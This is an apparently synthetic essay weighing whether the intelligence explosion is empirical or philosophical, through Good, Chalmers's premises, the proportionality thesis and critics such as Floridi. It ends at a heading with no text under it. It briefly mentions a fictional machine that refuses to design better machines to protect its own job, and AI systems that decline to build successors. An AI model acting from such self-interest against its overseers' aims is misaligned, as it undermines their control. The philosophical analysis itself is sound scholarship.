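# Is the intelligence explosion an empirical or a philosophical question?

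## What an intelligence explosion is, and what kinds of question it raises

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in machine intelligence to far above the human level, driven by AI systems that improve AI systems. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) define it as a chain of events by which human-level AI leads "fairly rapidly" to systems far more capable than humanity as a whole. Nobody has observed one, and PhilArchive, an open archive of philosophy papers, describes it as a "hypothesized event". People disagree about whether one will happen. They also disagree about whether data could settle the question, because part of the dispute is about what intelligence is.

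The name comes from the statistician I. J. Good, who defined an "ultraintelligent machine" in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. An "intelligence explosion" would then "unquestionably" follow, and human intelligence would fall far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

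The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, spells out a step that Good leaves implicit. If a machine designs machines better than any person can, it can design one better than any that people could design. People designed the machine itself, so it can design a successor better than itself. The successor is a better designer, so the same reasoning applies to it. This loop differs from ordinary technical progress because each machine designs the next, whereas a faster car does not help anyone design the next car.

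Good's *Review of D. R. Hartree, Calculating Instruments and Machines* (1951) already says that a machine would "probably" cross the threshold from man's inferior to his superior if it could do its own programming. In the same year, Alan Turing wrote that it "seems probable" that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers, a passage that Muehlhauser (2012) includes in a timeline of early arguments in *AI Risk & Opportunity*. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, then described how this might happen. People would first build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then, at many times the expense, one with that of a baby, and, for a small percentage more, one with that of the baby Newton. They would educate this machine, teach it how it works, and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. At this point, Good writes, there would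 "unquestionably" be an "explosive development in science". An endnote explains that "explosive" means far faster than has ever occurred in any science, so the claim concerns the speed of progress as well as the level of intelligence reached.

### Recursive self-improvement and its possible outcomes

Recursive self-improvement is the loop in which AI helps build better AI, which then helps more. An AI system might design better chips, make the next model cheaper to train, or adjust its own internal settings. Writers define the term more or less broadly. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord uses it for everything from humans doing almost all of the work to AI doing all of it, including cases where the gains soon die away. The AI developer Anthropic uses a narrower sense when it writes of "full" recursive self-improvement, which *When AI builds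 itself* (2026) connects with systems "capable of fully building their own successors".

The difference matters whenever someone announces that recursive self-improvement has begun. The coding agents that already write whole files for Anthropic's engineers meet Ord's wider definition, but the narrow one would require that the engineers were no longer needed. The wider definition is more convenient because it doesn't specify what the loop leads to, and at least four outcomes go by the same name.

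One is a speed-up, in which AI progress runs at a constant multiple of its earlier rate. In Ord's example, a tenfold speed-up would pack a decade of human-only progress into each year. The curve of progress keeps its shape but is compressed in time. Ord thinks even this could be dangerously fast.

In continuing acceleration, the rate of growth keeps rising, whatever the cause. Ord imagines a measure of intelligence that grows by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the one after. The acceleration may come from AI or just as well from companies buying more chips and hiring more researchers, so observing it does not by itself show that the loop is responsible.

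Acceleration is self-sustaining if it would continue without any further increase in computing power or human researchers. On a graph it can look the same as acceleration paid for by growing investment, so telling them apart means asking what would happen if those outside inputs stopped growing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) approaches this question through elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1 per cent change in another. The paper shows that net acceleration depends on the product of the elasticities around each feedback loop. In an invented example, making AI 1 per cent better raises research output by 0.8 per cent, and 1 per cent more research output makes AI 0.5 per cent better. The product is 0.4, so each trip round the loop produces an improvement only 40 per cent as large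 as the one before, and the effect dies away. If the product were above one, each improvement would be larger than the last. Using existing data, Cunningham and colleagues roughly calculate that the loops are not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration, though they seem to be getting stronger.

Singular growth is the extreme case, in which the modelled quantity reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord uses a toy example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. Suppose that AI does the research that doubles computing speed, and that each doubling makes the AI researchers twice as fast. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year, the third six months, and so on. These times add up to four years, by which point the model contains infinitely many doublings. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects this in reality. The usual view is that some limit would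 intervene first, and that the model can at best describe growth before that limit. Accelerating growth can also remain finite. If the series of 10, 20 and 30 per cent continued for ever, it would grow ever faster, roughly as e^(0.05t²) with t in months, but would still be finite on every date.

The word "singularity" makes these outcomes easy to confuse because, as Chalmers notes, people use it for rapid technological change in general, for Good's explosion, and for literal divergence to infinity. Good's claim could be true even if nothing physical can become infinite, and a company would need to show more than a doubling of its research speed to support it.

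### Empirical, conceptual and metaphysical questions

Whether tomorrow's 8.15 train will be late is an empirical question, because the answer depends on what happens and anyone can check it at the platform.

Whether chess is a sport is a conceptual question. Two people may know all the rules, have watched the same tournaments, and still disagree. Learning more about chess won't resolve their disagreement. They need to agree on what they mean by "sport", or notice that they mean different things.

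Metaphysical questions concern what is possible, or what something fundamentally is. A woman took the bus this morning and arrived late. Could she have walked instead? A camera can record her getting on the bus, but not that she could really have chosen to walk. If her colleagues blame her, they assume she could have. A metaphysical assumption in an argument is likewise one that the conclusion depends on but the argument does not test.

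A definition can turn a philosophical question into an empirical one. In his 1962 essay, Good recalls that when Turing asked whether a computer could think, he avoided metaphysics by defining "thinking" as the ability to answer questions over a teleprinter in a manner resembling a human being. Philosophers would now call this an operational definition, meaning one that fixes a term by a measuring procedure. Once people accept it, they can find out by experiment whether a given machine thinks. But someone who believes that thinking is more than giving suitable answers will reject the definition, and can accept every test result without concluding that the machine thinks.

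### The four parts of the claim

"There will be an intelligence explosion" runs together several claims, and they are not all of one kind.

Part of the question is what "more intelligent" means. Ord points out that researchers have no agreed conception of intelligence to measure. Most benchmarks measure the share of tasks that a system completes. The AI researcher François Chollet holds that intelligence is instead how efficiently a system learns new abilities, measured as capability per unit of data, computing power or other input. These two measures could rank the same pair of systems in opposite orders.

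Even with an agreed ranking, we would still have to choose a scale. Chess players have Elo ratings, and a fixed gain in Elo multiplies a player's odds of beating a given opponent by a fixed factor. A program that gains the same number of points every year is therefore improving steadily by its rating but exponentially by its odds, so whether its progress is accelerating depends on the scale. Singular growth is less sensitive to the choice, as Ord shows, because when a quantity grows without bound, so does its logarithm. But the choice can still matter, since the average time between a system's errors goes to infinity when its reliability reaches 100 per cent.

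Another part is whether machines far above the human level can exist at all. This is partly a metaphysical question, for instance about whether the mind is a mechanism that a machine could match, and partly a question for mathematics and physics. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue in a 2022 book that human-level AI is mathematically impossible, because nobody can model a system as complex as the human brain in a form that a computer can run. William Rapaport replied in 2024 that they had shown only that it is impossible in practice with current mathematical techniques, not that it is logically impossible (abstracts of both works are on PhilArchive). Good considered in 1962 whether machine intelligence might have a ceiling, and thought it "odds on" that it does not.

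The next claim is the conditional one, that an explosion would follow if AI came to do most AI research. Its truth depends on facts, even though its "if" makes it look like a point of logic. These facts include how long each round of the loop takes and the returns to research effort, meaning how much further progress a given increase in effort produces as the easier ideas are used up. A person can accept the conditional claim while doubting that AI will ever do most of the research, or reject it while expecting AI to do most of the research soon.

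The remaining question is whether and when the explosion will happen. The answer is a forecast, which depends on everything above and also on money, chip supply, laws, wars and decisions to stop AI development.

Good's text contains all four parts, which the table below restates in plain words. The forecast in the last row comes from the conclusions of his paper, and the other rows come from the famous passage.

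| What Good claims | Part of the claim |
|---|---|
| An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses every person at all intellectual activities | Meaning |
| Designing machines is an intellectual activity | Meaning |
| Such a machine could design better machines | Possibility |
| An explosion would then follow and leave human intelligence far behind | Conditional claim |
| More probably than not, someone will build the machine within the twentieth century | Whether and when |

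The proviso about a docile machine does not fit any of these rows, because it is about what people would gain from an explosion and whether they would keep control of it.

The row for the conditional claim includes the word "unquestionably", which does not belong there. Good's definition implies that an ultraintelligent machine is a better designer than any person, and so could design a better machine if one is possible. But the definition doesn't imply any particular speed, and an explosion in Good's sense is faster than anything science has seen. If each machine needed thirty years to design, build and test its successor, every clause before "unquestionably" would still hold and each machine would be better than the last, but there would be no explosion. Ruling out that case requires knowing how long each round takes and how quickly good ideas run out.

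We also have to know that the machines will do what they are able to do. Good mentions a science-fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job, and he answers that the machine could gradually improve itself instead. That is a reasonable prediction about how machines would behave, but it is still a prediction. Good's word "unquestionably" makes a conditional forecast sound as certain as a deduction, and some readers have accepted it as one. A Gizmodo article about Good calls the passage "a simple and elegant proof".

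Good was more careful in the sentences around it. He thought it only "fairly probable" that whoever could build a machine of ordinary human ability could have an ultraintelligent one for twice the cost, and he described the conclusions of the 1965 paper as primarily his own opinions. In 1962 he had guessed 1978 for the date and warned that his expectations might be wrong. Both 1978 and the end of the century passed without an ultraintelligent machine. That counts against Good's timing but not against his conditional claim, which could not be tested without such a machine.

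Later writers treat the claim in three ways. Some treat it as a forecast. In a research note for METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, two of the economists behind the elasticity model say they study recursive self-improvement to forecast capabilities and to learn whether to expect an acceleration. Others treat it as an argument from premises. Chalmers, for example, sets out the premises so that opponents can see which one they must deny. Still others treat it as an untested assumption and ask what believers in superhuman AI have taken for granted. The technology writer Kevin Kelly takes this view in *The AI Cargo Cult* (2017), subtitled "The Myth of a Superhuman AI".

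## Arguments from premises: Good, Chalmers and their critics

In a famous passage, Good argues from a definition to an intelligence explosion in three sentences. Chalmers divides the same reasoning into numbered premises. His 2010 paper drew 26 commentaries from philosophers, AI researchers and others, and he answered them in 2012. In that reply, he counts about seven commentators as wholehearted sceptics and notes that only three of those engaged with his premises in detail.

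### The three premises

Chalmers starts by naming three levels of machine. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. In slightly different words from his, the argument is:

1. AI will exist before long, absent defeaters.
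2. If AI exists, AI+ will exist soon after, absent defeaters.
3. If AI+ exists, AI++ will exist soon after, absent defeaters.
4. Therefore AI++ will exist before too long, absent defeaters.

Chalmers calls his three premises the equivalence premise (machines match us), the extension premise (they go somewhat beyond us) and the amplification premise (they go far beyond us).

"Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. These figures are more cautious than those of earlier writers such as the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who predicted in 1996 that the singularity would come by 2021. Chalmers wrote in 2010 that human-level AI within three decades would surprise him, though he put the chance of it before 2100 at over one-half. The long time spans make the premises easier to defend but harder to test, because a forecast for the next few centuries cannot be proved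 wrong within its readers' lifetimes.

A defeater is anything that prevents intelligent systems, whether human or artificial, from using their capacity to create intelligent systems. Nuclear war, a law against AI research or a general loss of interest could each be a defeater. Chalmers does not count everything that would prevent an explosion as a defeater, because the conclusion would then be close to trivial. If well-funded researchers tried for centuries to build AI+ and failed because the problem was too hard, the argument would be wrong. He admits in a footnote that the line is blurry. If a laboratory ran out of electricity for its computers, we could say either that circumstances had stopped it from using its capacity or that it never had the capacity.

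He defends the equivalence premise mainly by arguing that the brain is a machine, that people will be able to emulate it, and that the emulation would be an AI. Emulating a brain means simulating its internal processes closely enough to reproduce roughly how the person behaves. He also argues that because evolution, a blind process, produced human intelligence, people, who can plan ahead, should be able to produce it much faster.

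The philosophers Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom found a weakness in the argument from evolution. Even if intelligence evolved on only one planet in a trillion, the inhabitants of that planet would see that evolution had succeeded, so our own existence is little evidence of how difficult the process was. Chalmers offers some answers in his reply, but concludes that the evolutionary argument should have "a secondary role" behind the argument from emulation.

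The equivalence premise is partly empirical and partly metaphysical. Whether engineers can emulate a brain by a given century is a question about technology and neuroscience, but someone who believes that a nonphysical mind steers the brain will deny that the brain is a machine. Chalmers is sympathetic to some forms of dualism, the view that consciousness is not physical. He thinks the evidence is against a nonphysical mind whose effects on behaviour nobody could emulate, but does not regard the matter as "entirely settled". Roger Penrose holds that the brain relies on quantum processes that no ordinary computer can reproduce. Chalmers replies that engineers could then build a device that uses the same processes, since the argument does not require AI to be an ordinary computer.

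The extension premise depends on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Human reproduction already creates human-level intelligence, but it is not obviously extendible, because parents cannot have cleverer children by getting better at reproducing. Brain emulation has the same problem, because copying a brain more accurately does not make the copy more intelligent. So emulation, his main support for the equivalence premise, does not by itself support the extension premise. He replies that emulated brains running on fast hardware could help us find an extendible method.

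If a method is extendible, it follows by definition that people can extend it and get AI+. Chalmers writes that "the only question" is whether the method that first produces AI will be extendible. That is an empirical question about engineering, and the evidence has moved in his favour since 2010, because today's leading systems come from machine learning, one of the methods he expected to be extendible.

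The amplification premise is Good's explosion itself. Chalmers calls the first AI+ "AI₁" and its creator "AI₀", and writes δ (delta) for the difference in intelligence between them. To count as the next machine in the series, a machine must be the work of the one before and exceed it by at least δ. He then reasons in three steps:

- If any AI+ exists, there is an AI₁.
- Absent defeaters, every machine in the series creates the next.
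- If the series never ends, it eventually reaches AI++.

Chalmers states what supports each step. He calls the first step "true by definition". The middle step rests on three claims, two of which he calls definitional: that each machine in the series exceeds its creator, and that a system with a capacity will use it absent defeaters. The third, which he calls a "substantive claim", is that a machine significantly more intelligent than its predecessor can create a machine significantly more intelligent than any its predecessor could create. No definition guarantees this third claim, and the deduction fails without it.

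The last step depends on the choice of scale. Chalmers concedes that if the argument works for one measure of intelligence, it almost certainly fails for some rescaled version of that measure, perhaps a logarithmic one. He therefore limits the argument to measures that fit our ordinary sense of "far more intelligent". He also suggests treating δ as a ratio and AI++ as a fixed multiple of human intelligence, such as 100 times. This solves the mathematical problem, but whether 100 times the human level on a given scale counts as "superintelligence" is still a conceptual question.

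### The proportionality thesis

Chalmers's substantive claim assumes what he calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems.

Suppose a designer scores 100 on some measure of intelligence and builds a machine that scores 110. In a constant chain, each machine builds a successor 10 per cent better than itself. In a halving chain, each gain is half the last, so the scores rise by 10 points, then 5, then 2.5.

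| Generation | Constant chain | Halving chain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 121 | 115 |
| 3 | 133.1 | 117.5 |
| 10 | 259 | 119.98 |
| 49 | 10,672 | just under 120 |

The constant chain grows without limit and passes 100 times the starting score at generation 49. The halving chain never reaches 120, because its gains of 10, 5, 2.5 and so on always total less than 20. (If the percentage gain halves instead, from 10 to 5 to 2.5 per cent and so on, the limit is about 121.) Every machine in both chains is more intelligent than its creator and designs something better than itself. Good's reasoning about design therefore holds equally for both, and only the size of the returns determines whether there is an explosion.

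The computer scientist Drew McDermott raised the converging case as an objection in *Response to 'The Singularity' by David Chalmers* (2012). As Chalmers reports the argument, a series of exponentially shrinking increases reaches a limit. Chalmers answers that the definitions exclude such a series, since every machine must exceed its creator by at least δ. He is formally right. The halving chain's second machine gains 5 points when the definition requires at least 10, so it doesn't qualify as AI₂. But excluding the halving chain by definition does not make it less likely to happen. The exclusion only means that McDermott should deny the premise that each machine creates the next, which Chalmers agrees is open to question.

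Some definitions include the disputed assumption in the term. The Alignment Forum's *Intelligence explosion* defines an explosion as what happens if a machine gets "fast, consistent returns" over an extended period from work on its own cognitive powers. The halving chain doesn't meet this definition at any stage. An intelligence explosion is then fast by definition, but people can still dispute whether any machine will ever get such returns.

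Shrinking gains can still add up without limit. Gains of 10 points, then 10/2, then 10/3 and so on would do so, but the chain would need 12,367 generations to double its starting score. The constant chain's 49 generations would fit into fifty years only if each machine designed and built its successor in about a year. Chalmers supports "soon after" with a separate premise that AI+ will run on hardware much faster than the human brain.

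Chalmers argues for the proportionality thesis on the grounds that relatively small differences in design ability between people seem to produce large differences in what they design. In his example, Turing designs a computer and an average person designs "nothing of importance". He also expects a 10 per cent increase in the relevant abilities to lead to breakthroughs, and so to gains of more than 10 per cent in the next generation.

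These reasons are suggestive at best. Turing also had the mathematics of his predecessors and the help of engineers, so we cannot credit the whole difference to his intelligence. The example also covers only one step, from a designer to a design. The thesis must hold over many steps, with each design becoming the next designer, and human history has no clear example of such a sequence.

Chalmers notes that the thesis need only hold for one type of machine that we can build, over as many generations as it takes to reach superintelligence, rather than for all possible systems or for ever. This weaker thesis avoids objections about infinity and about machines that nobody would build, but the constant chain still needs 49 successful steps in a row.

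In 2012, Chalmers described a parody of Good's argument that a teacher in a Berkeley audience had suggested to him. In the parody, we train a superteacher who surpasses every existing teacher at all teaching activities. Teaching teachers is one of those activities, so the superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Chalmers doubts that we could train a superteacher. He also doubts that a teacher who is 10 per cent better produces pupils who are 10 per cent better at teaching, since the human brain limits what any teacher can achieve.

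The parody has the same form as Good's argument, but it persuades hardly anyone. Good's version must therefore be more plausible because of some fact about machines, such as that engineers can redesign a computer but a teacher can't redesign a pupil's brain. How much this difference helps his argument depends on how much improvement redesign yields.

Chalmers expressed "mild disappointment" that none of his commentators had focused on the proportionality thesis, because he thought the success of his arguments might depend largely on it. Others have since examined the thesis. The philosopher David Thorstad has criticised the growth assumptions behind the argument for an explosion, and economists have tried to estimate the returns to research from data.

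### What could prevent an explosion

Chalmers sums up his analysis as "self-amplification plus correlation plus manifestation = singularity". An increase in some ability must increase the ability to create systems with more of it, other abilities that we care about must rise with it, and the systems must use these abilities. He names a class of obstacle for each condition.

Structural obstacles, such as an upper limit on intelligence, would prevent an ability from amplifying itself. Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had recently come close to such a limit. In *Is Superintelligence Impossible?*, a later conversation with Dennett, he remarks that the hundred billion or so human minds so far fill only "the tiniest corner" of the space of possible minds. That makes it likely that very different minds are possible, but it doesn't make it likely that many of them are better designers,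 or that we could find them. Similarly, most possible arrangements of a car's parts would not make a faster car.

Another structural obstacle is that humans may not be able to create anything more intelligent than themselves, even if such a thing is possible. Chalmers thinks his arguments for the equivalence and extension premises make this unlikely. He also considers the worry that designers who improve a system step by step will get stuck at a point where every small change makes it worse, even if a better design exists. He replies that designers can notice a promising design that is quite different from the current one and "leap" to it.

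Chalmers takes diminishing returns more seriously than any other structural obstacle. If they do set in, he appeals to speed instead. In his 2012 reply, he imagines a being that achieves in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project achieved in five years. Even if its ideas were no better than theirs, he says, it would be at least as far above us as we are above a dog. Yet in his 2010 paper he assumed that being faster does not by itself make a system more intelligent. Under that assumption, this being would not be superintelligent, though its effect on the world might be as great as if it were. People who agreed on every fact about it could therefore still disagree about whether an *intelligence* explosion had taken place.

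Correlation obstacles arise if the self-amplifying ability can increase without improving other abilities. A series of machines might become ever better at programming without becoming better at science or at making peace. Chalmers calls the extent of the correlation a "substantive open question". He suspects that enough abilities would improve together to make any explosion interesting, but he does not claim to have shown this.

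Manifestation obstacles are the defeaters in the original argument. Chalmers thinks the most likely ones are motivational, such as a government ban. AI+ systems might also decline to create successors, as the machine does in the story Good mentions, or people might have designed them to decline.

When Chalmers discussed this with cadets and staff at West Point, the US military academy, the consensus was that the US government would not try to prevent AI+, because another country might then build it first. This is a guess about politics, and he does not present it as more than that. It shows why his conclusion includes the words "absent defeaters", since we cannot learn what governments will decide by analysing machine intelligence.

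### Objections to the word "intelligence"

The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci heard Chalmers present the argument in New York in November 2009, before the paper came out, and attacked it on his blog, Rationally Speaking (2009). He complained that Chalmers had refused to define AI, AI+ and AI++, had given no positive reasons for his premises, and had left it to others to prove him wrong. He also thought the clause about defeaters reduced the argument to "X is true (unless something proves X not to be true)". Pigliucci wrote that when audience members asked about intelligence, Chalmers fell back on an unspecified quantity called "G".

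A reader commented below the post, with a link to a recording, that Chalmers did define his terms. The paper also defines all three levels, restricts what counts as a defeater and argues for each premise. But part of the objection still stands, because saying that AI++ is as far above us as we are above a mouse requires a scale that measures both distances, and nobody has one. Chalmers calls the existence of such a measure a "simplifying assumption". Pigliucci's complaint about missing reasons is also fairer for the proportionality thesis than for the other premises, since Chalmers claims only "some plausibility" for that thesis.

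A related objection is that intelligence may not be a single quantity. Psychologists have found that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and many explain this by a general factor called *g*. But the pattern may not hold for machines, since a program can play excellent chess and be unable to do anything else. Computer scientists have proposed formal measures meant to cover any system, but Chalmers tries to do without a general measure.

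Chalmers replaces intelligence with two abilities, G and H. G amplifies itself, as programming does, and H is an ability we care about, such as a particular kind of scientific reasoning. Suppose that we can build a system with 1.1 times our own level of G, and that whenever one system has more G than another, the best system it can build has more G than the best the other can build, by at least the same ratio. The system we build can then build one with at least 1.1² times our level, and after n steps the level is at least 1.1ⁿ times ours. If a high enough level of G always brings any given level of H, then H rises without limit too.

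This version answers the objection that "intelligence" is too vague, because we can choose something more specific and test for it. We still have to find out empirically whether each choice of G amplifies itself and whether each H rises with G. Chalmers considers the capacity to be happy as an example of H. He does not find it especially plausible that better designers would be happier, but thinks it somewhat more plausible that they could create happy systems.

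The philosophers John Searle and Ned Block raise a different difficulty by arguing that a system could behave exactly as an intelligent person does and still lack a mind. Chalmers rejects this view elsewhere, but here he avoids the dispute by measuring intelligence "wholly in terms of behavior and behavioral dispositions". By that measure, a machine that designs a better machine has shown the relevant ability, whether or not it has a mind. He adds that systems with apparently superintelligent outputs would transform the world even if they were not truly intelligent or conscious.

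A behavioural measure leaves out consciousness, understanding and intentionality, the property of being about something, as a thought about Paris is about Paris. We can still use such a measure to judge whether each machine can build a better one, because building is behaviour. But it doesn't settle whether the result would be a mind, a question Turing's teleprinter test also leaves open.

Several commentators pressed this point in 2012. The neuroscientist Susan Greenfield stressed understanding, and others stressed having a body or belonging to a culture. Chalmers replies that the critics can substitute their own account of intelligence into the argument. If intelligence is understanding, he says, a system with greater understanding can create a system with greater understanding still. If intelligence requires a body and a culture, engineers can build robots that live among other intelligent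 systems.

Daniel Dennett objected that any measure of intelligence people devise will be too centred on human beings. Chalmers replied that it will at least measure something people care about. The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord argued that an ordinary computer can never create a machine of a more powerful computational class, so it can never lead to superintelligence. Chalmers replied that if human minds belong to the same class as ordinary computers, then so do mice, apes and Einstein, and the class may also include systems much more intelligent than Einstein.

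These replies protect the argument from disputes about words, but each substitution needs its own proportionality thesis. A machine with a deeper understanding of physics might not be able to build one with a still deeper understanding, because it may know little about building minds.

### Intelligence and techne

Jebari and Lundborg (2018), in *The intelligence explosion revisited*, question whether design ability belongs to an individual mind. They distinguish intelligence, an individual's cognitive capacity, from "techne", a more general ability to solve problems using things such as technological artefacts. They argue that human intelligence has not changed much over historical time, while human techne has improved considerably. A person born in 1500 might have been as clever as a modern engineer but could not have designed an aeroplane engine.

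Jebari and Lundborg's distinction weakens Good's inference from intelligence to design. If people build better machines mainly because they have better tools and methods, then a machine that is merely cleverer than an engineer may not be a much better designer. Chalmers recognises this possibility, saying that more intelligent systems "need not be better designers". But he mentions it as one way the proportionality thesis might fail, whereas Jebari and Lundborg give a historical reason to take it seriously.

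They also argue that techne varies more between people than intelligence does, so machines would probably overtake human techne in a transition that is "prolonged rather than explosive". A machine that improves at a given rate takes longer to cross a wider human range. They conclude that human organisations could keep AI under control. However, the width of the range does not determine how fast the machine improves, and a chain with large enough returns would cross even a wide range quickly. A machine also would not need to repeat the centuries that people spent developing their techne, since it could start with existing human tools and knowledge.

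The writer Magnus Vinding takes a similar idea further in *When Machines Improve Machines* (2020). He argues that improving machines comes down to advancing the whole economy, a task in which nearly all people and machines already take part. On his view, the question of whether intelligence can explode is basically whether the economy can. He accepts that economic growth has sped up sharply in the past, but sees reasons for scepticism in recent trends in growth and computer hardware.

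Chalmers considers growth of this collective kind in his exchange with the economist Robin Hanson. Hanson found the conclusion about AI++ too weak to be significant, because rising IQ scores and cultural development would eventually produce the same result without AI. Chalmers answers that three IQ points per decade would add only 90 points in 300 years, which might reach AI+ but not AI++. He allows that economic and cultural development may be more powerful, but sees little reason to expect it to raise a community's intelligence within centuries by as much as the difference between a mouse and a human.

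If Vinding is right that better machines depend on the whole economy, this answer is a problem for Chalmers too. His argument requires AI to bring about faster improvement than he expects from economic and cultural development alone. AI might do this by supplying far more researchers, working far faster, than any economy has had. The outcome then depends on a question about industry that no definition of intelligence can answer, namely how much of the work of improving AI takes place in software, where such researchers could work quickly, and how much requires factories, power stations and experiments.

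### A review of evidence instead of a deduction

Muehlhauser and Salamon's 2012 chapter reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. They review the evidence on whether there is a substantial chance of human-level AI before 2100, and a good chance that vastly superhuman AI would follow. They weigh things that could slow progress, such as a shortage of easy discoveries, against things that could speed it up, such as better hardware and the money to be made. They argue that AI could go beyond the human level because a program can run on more hardware, copy itself and change its own code.

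If one of Chalmers's premises is false, his argument fails, even though its conclusion might still be true. Muehlhauser and Salamon's case can lose one consideration and be only somewhat weaker. But a reader can't check a "good chance" the way they would check a deduction, because there is no rule for how much each consideration should count.

The evidence also supports some parts of Muehlhauser and Salamon's claim better than others. Software is easy to copy, so if one program could do the work of a good engineer, a company could soon have thousands of them. That is a strong reason to think machines could outperform people, but a weaker reason to think each improvement would lead to another of the same size, because a thousand copies may all get stuck on the same problem. The proportionality thesis is not one of their numbered premises, but they need something like it if the explosion is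 to go on for long.

They also answer another of McDermott's objections, this one from computer science. Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, which means that for some problems, checking a proposed solution is easy but no efficient method of finding one exists. McDermott argued that, if this is true, no method of building AI can be extendible in the way that an explosion requires. Muehlhauser and Salamon agree that the conjecture is probably true but deny that it makes an explosion less plausible. An explosion requires machines that vastly outperform people, and they would not have to solve every hard problem efficiently to do so, since people cannot either.

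## The charge that the explosion is assumed, not shown

Chalmers wanted sceptics to say which of his premises they rejected. Many critics don't name one, but complain that believers have never given good enough reasons to expect an explosion. Some object to the reasoning, some to the lack of observations, and some to the idea that sceptics should have to disprove anything.

### From "could" to "will"

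Someone who shows that machines could improve themselves far beyond the human level still has to show that they are likely to, because "could" covers very different claims. A married bachelor is logically impossible, because the description contradicts itself. A perpetual-motion machine is logically possible, but the laws of physics rule it out. Both logic and physics allow a fair coin to land heads a hundred times in a row, but the chance is about 1 in 10³⁰.

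The philosopher Luciano Floridi thinks believers in an explosion have not done this. In *Should we be afraid of AI?* (2016), he quotes Good's passage alongside later warnings from Stephen Hawking, Bill Gates and Elon Musk. By "true AI" he means the kind in films such as *2001: A Space Odyssey*, on which Good was a consultant. He grants that it is "not logically impossible" but calls it "utterly implausible", because nobody knows how to begin engineering it and people understand very little about their own brains.

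Floridi makes the point more sharply in a newspaper article, *Humans have nothing to fear from intelligent machines*. Hawking had said that full AI "could spell the end of the human race". Floridi replies that Hawking is right, but that the same is true of the appearance of the Four Horsemen of the Apocalypse. The harm an event would do is not evidence that it will happen.

In an angry reply, the technology news site The Next Web (2016) argued that something can still happen even if it has not happened yet, and that the "unrelenting logic of Moore's Law" makes the danger a matter of common sense. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The first point is true but does not refute Floridi's, since he had already granted the possibility. On the second, the site did not explain how more transistors would lead to a dangerous intelligence.

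A better reply is to challenge Floridi's reason for finding true AI implausible. Chalmers gave a similar reply in 2012 to another critic, the AI researcher Igor Aleksander, who held that people would need complete knowledge of themselves to design something more intelligent. Chalmers pointed out that engineers could emulate a brain by brute force and understand it afterwards, and that machine learning might take a very different route from human intelligence. Events since 2016 support Chalmers. Floridi's example of the state of AI that year was Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned to praise Hitler from Twitter users and lasted sixteen hours. Coding agents now write whole files for Anthropic's engineers, although nobody can explain in detail how the models behind them work.

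Floridi could answer that these agents are still not true AI. In the newspaper article, he says that Deep Blue and Watson, the IBM programs that beat human champions at chess and a television quiz, have no understanding or consciousness. In the later *Ultraintelligent Machines, Singularity, and Other Sci-fi Distractions about AI*, he describes AI as successful agency without intelligence, and calls singularity scenarios "at best distracting and at worst irresponsible". But if machines can act successfully without intelligence in his sense, they might also design better machines without it. So his doubts about artificial minds have little bearing on an explosion measured by what machines can build.

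He can still fairly ask how likely it is, and the answers are rough. Chalmers expects that by the end of this century people will be able to simulate individual brain cells and their connections very well. He allows a second century for the rest of the brain's structure and a third for the body and its surroundings. He thinks these estimates are reasonable but admits they are "seat-of-the-pants" and "not science".

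### The comparison with religious faith

Floridi jokes that believers in an explosion belong to the "Church of Singularitarians" and disbelievers to the "Church of AItheists", and he thinks both are mistaken. Bringsjord and Bringsjord (2011) make the religious comparison in earnest in *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Fideism* describes fideism as the view that faith is in some sense independent of reason, or even hostile to it.

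Selmer and Alexander Bringsjord classify people who believe in weighty, unseen things by their reasons for believing. Rationalists rely on arguments, ideally proofs, and empiricists rely on observations. The Bringsjords find neither kind of evidence for the singularity, so they conclude that people who believe in it are fideists, who rely on faith. They add that even religious believers such as Descartes, Pascal and Leibniz thought fideism little more than wishful thinking.

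The charge is about the grounds for believing in an intelligence explosion, so it could be correct even if an explosion happened next year. Someone who bets on a lottery number from a dream and wins still had no good reason to expect to win.

In a forum thread, *[LINK] Charlie Stross*, a commenter objected that the paper promises to debunk arguments for the singularity, which means that believers have arguments. Someone who believes because of a bad argument is making a mistake, but is not relying on faith alone. This is a fair objection to the word "fideist", but it does not show that the arguments are good.

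Chalmers's 2012 reply answers a different paper by Selmer Bringsjord, about the limits of computers, and does not take up the charge. But he says there that he has no "knockdown argument" that superintelligence is possible, so he is not claiming a proof. A reader can find his premises more or less probable. If you think there is an 80 per cent chance of human-level AI within the time he allows, an 80 per cent chance that AI+ would follow it, and the same chance that AI++ would follow that, you should give his conclusion at least a 51 per cent chance. You would not be relying on faith, even without a proof or an observation of the event, just as an engineer does not rely on faith in believing that a new bridge will stand for a century.

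Nobody can point to other intelligence explosions the way the engineer can point to other bridges, so each 80 per cent may be no more than an educated guess. The Bringsjords' charge therefore fits a believer who is much more confident than the premises allow, or who would stay just as confident if the premises failed. We can identify such believers only by asking what would change their minds, and some sceptics would answer that question no better.

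### Sixty years without an explosion

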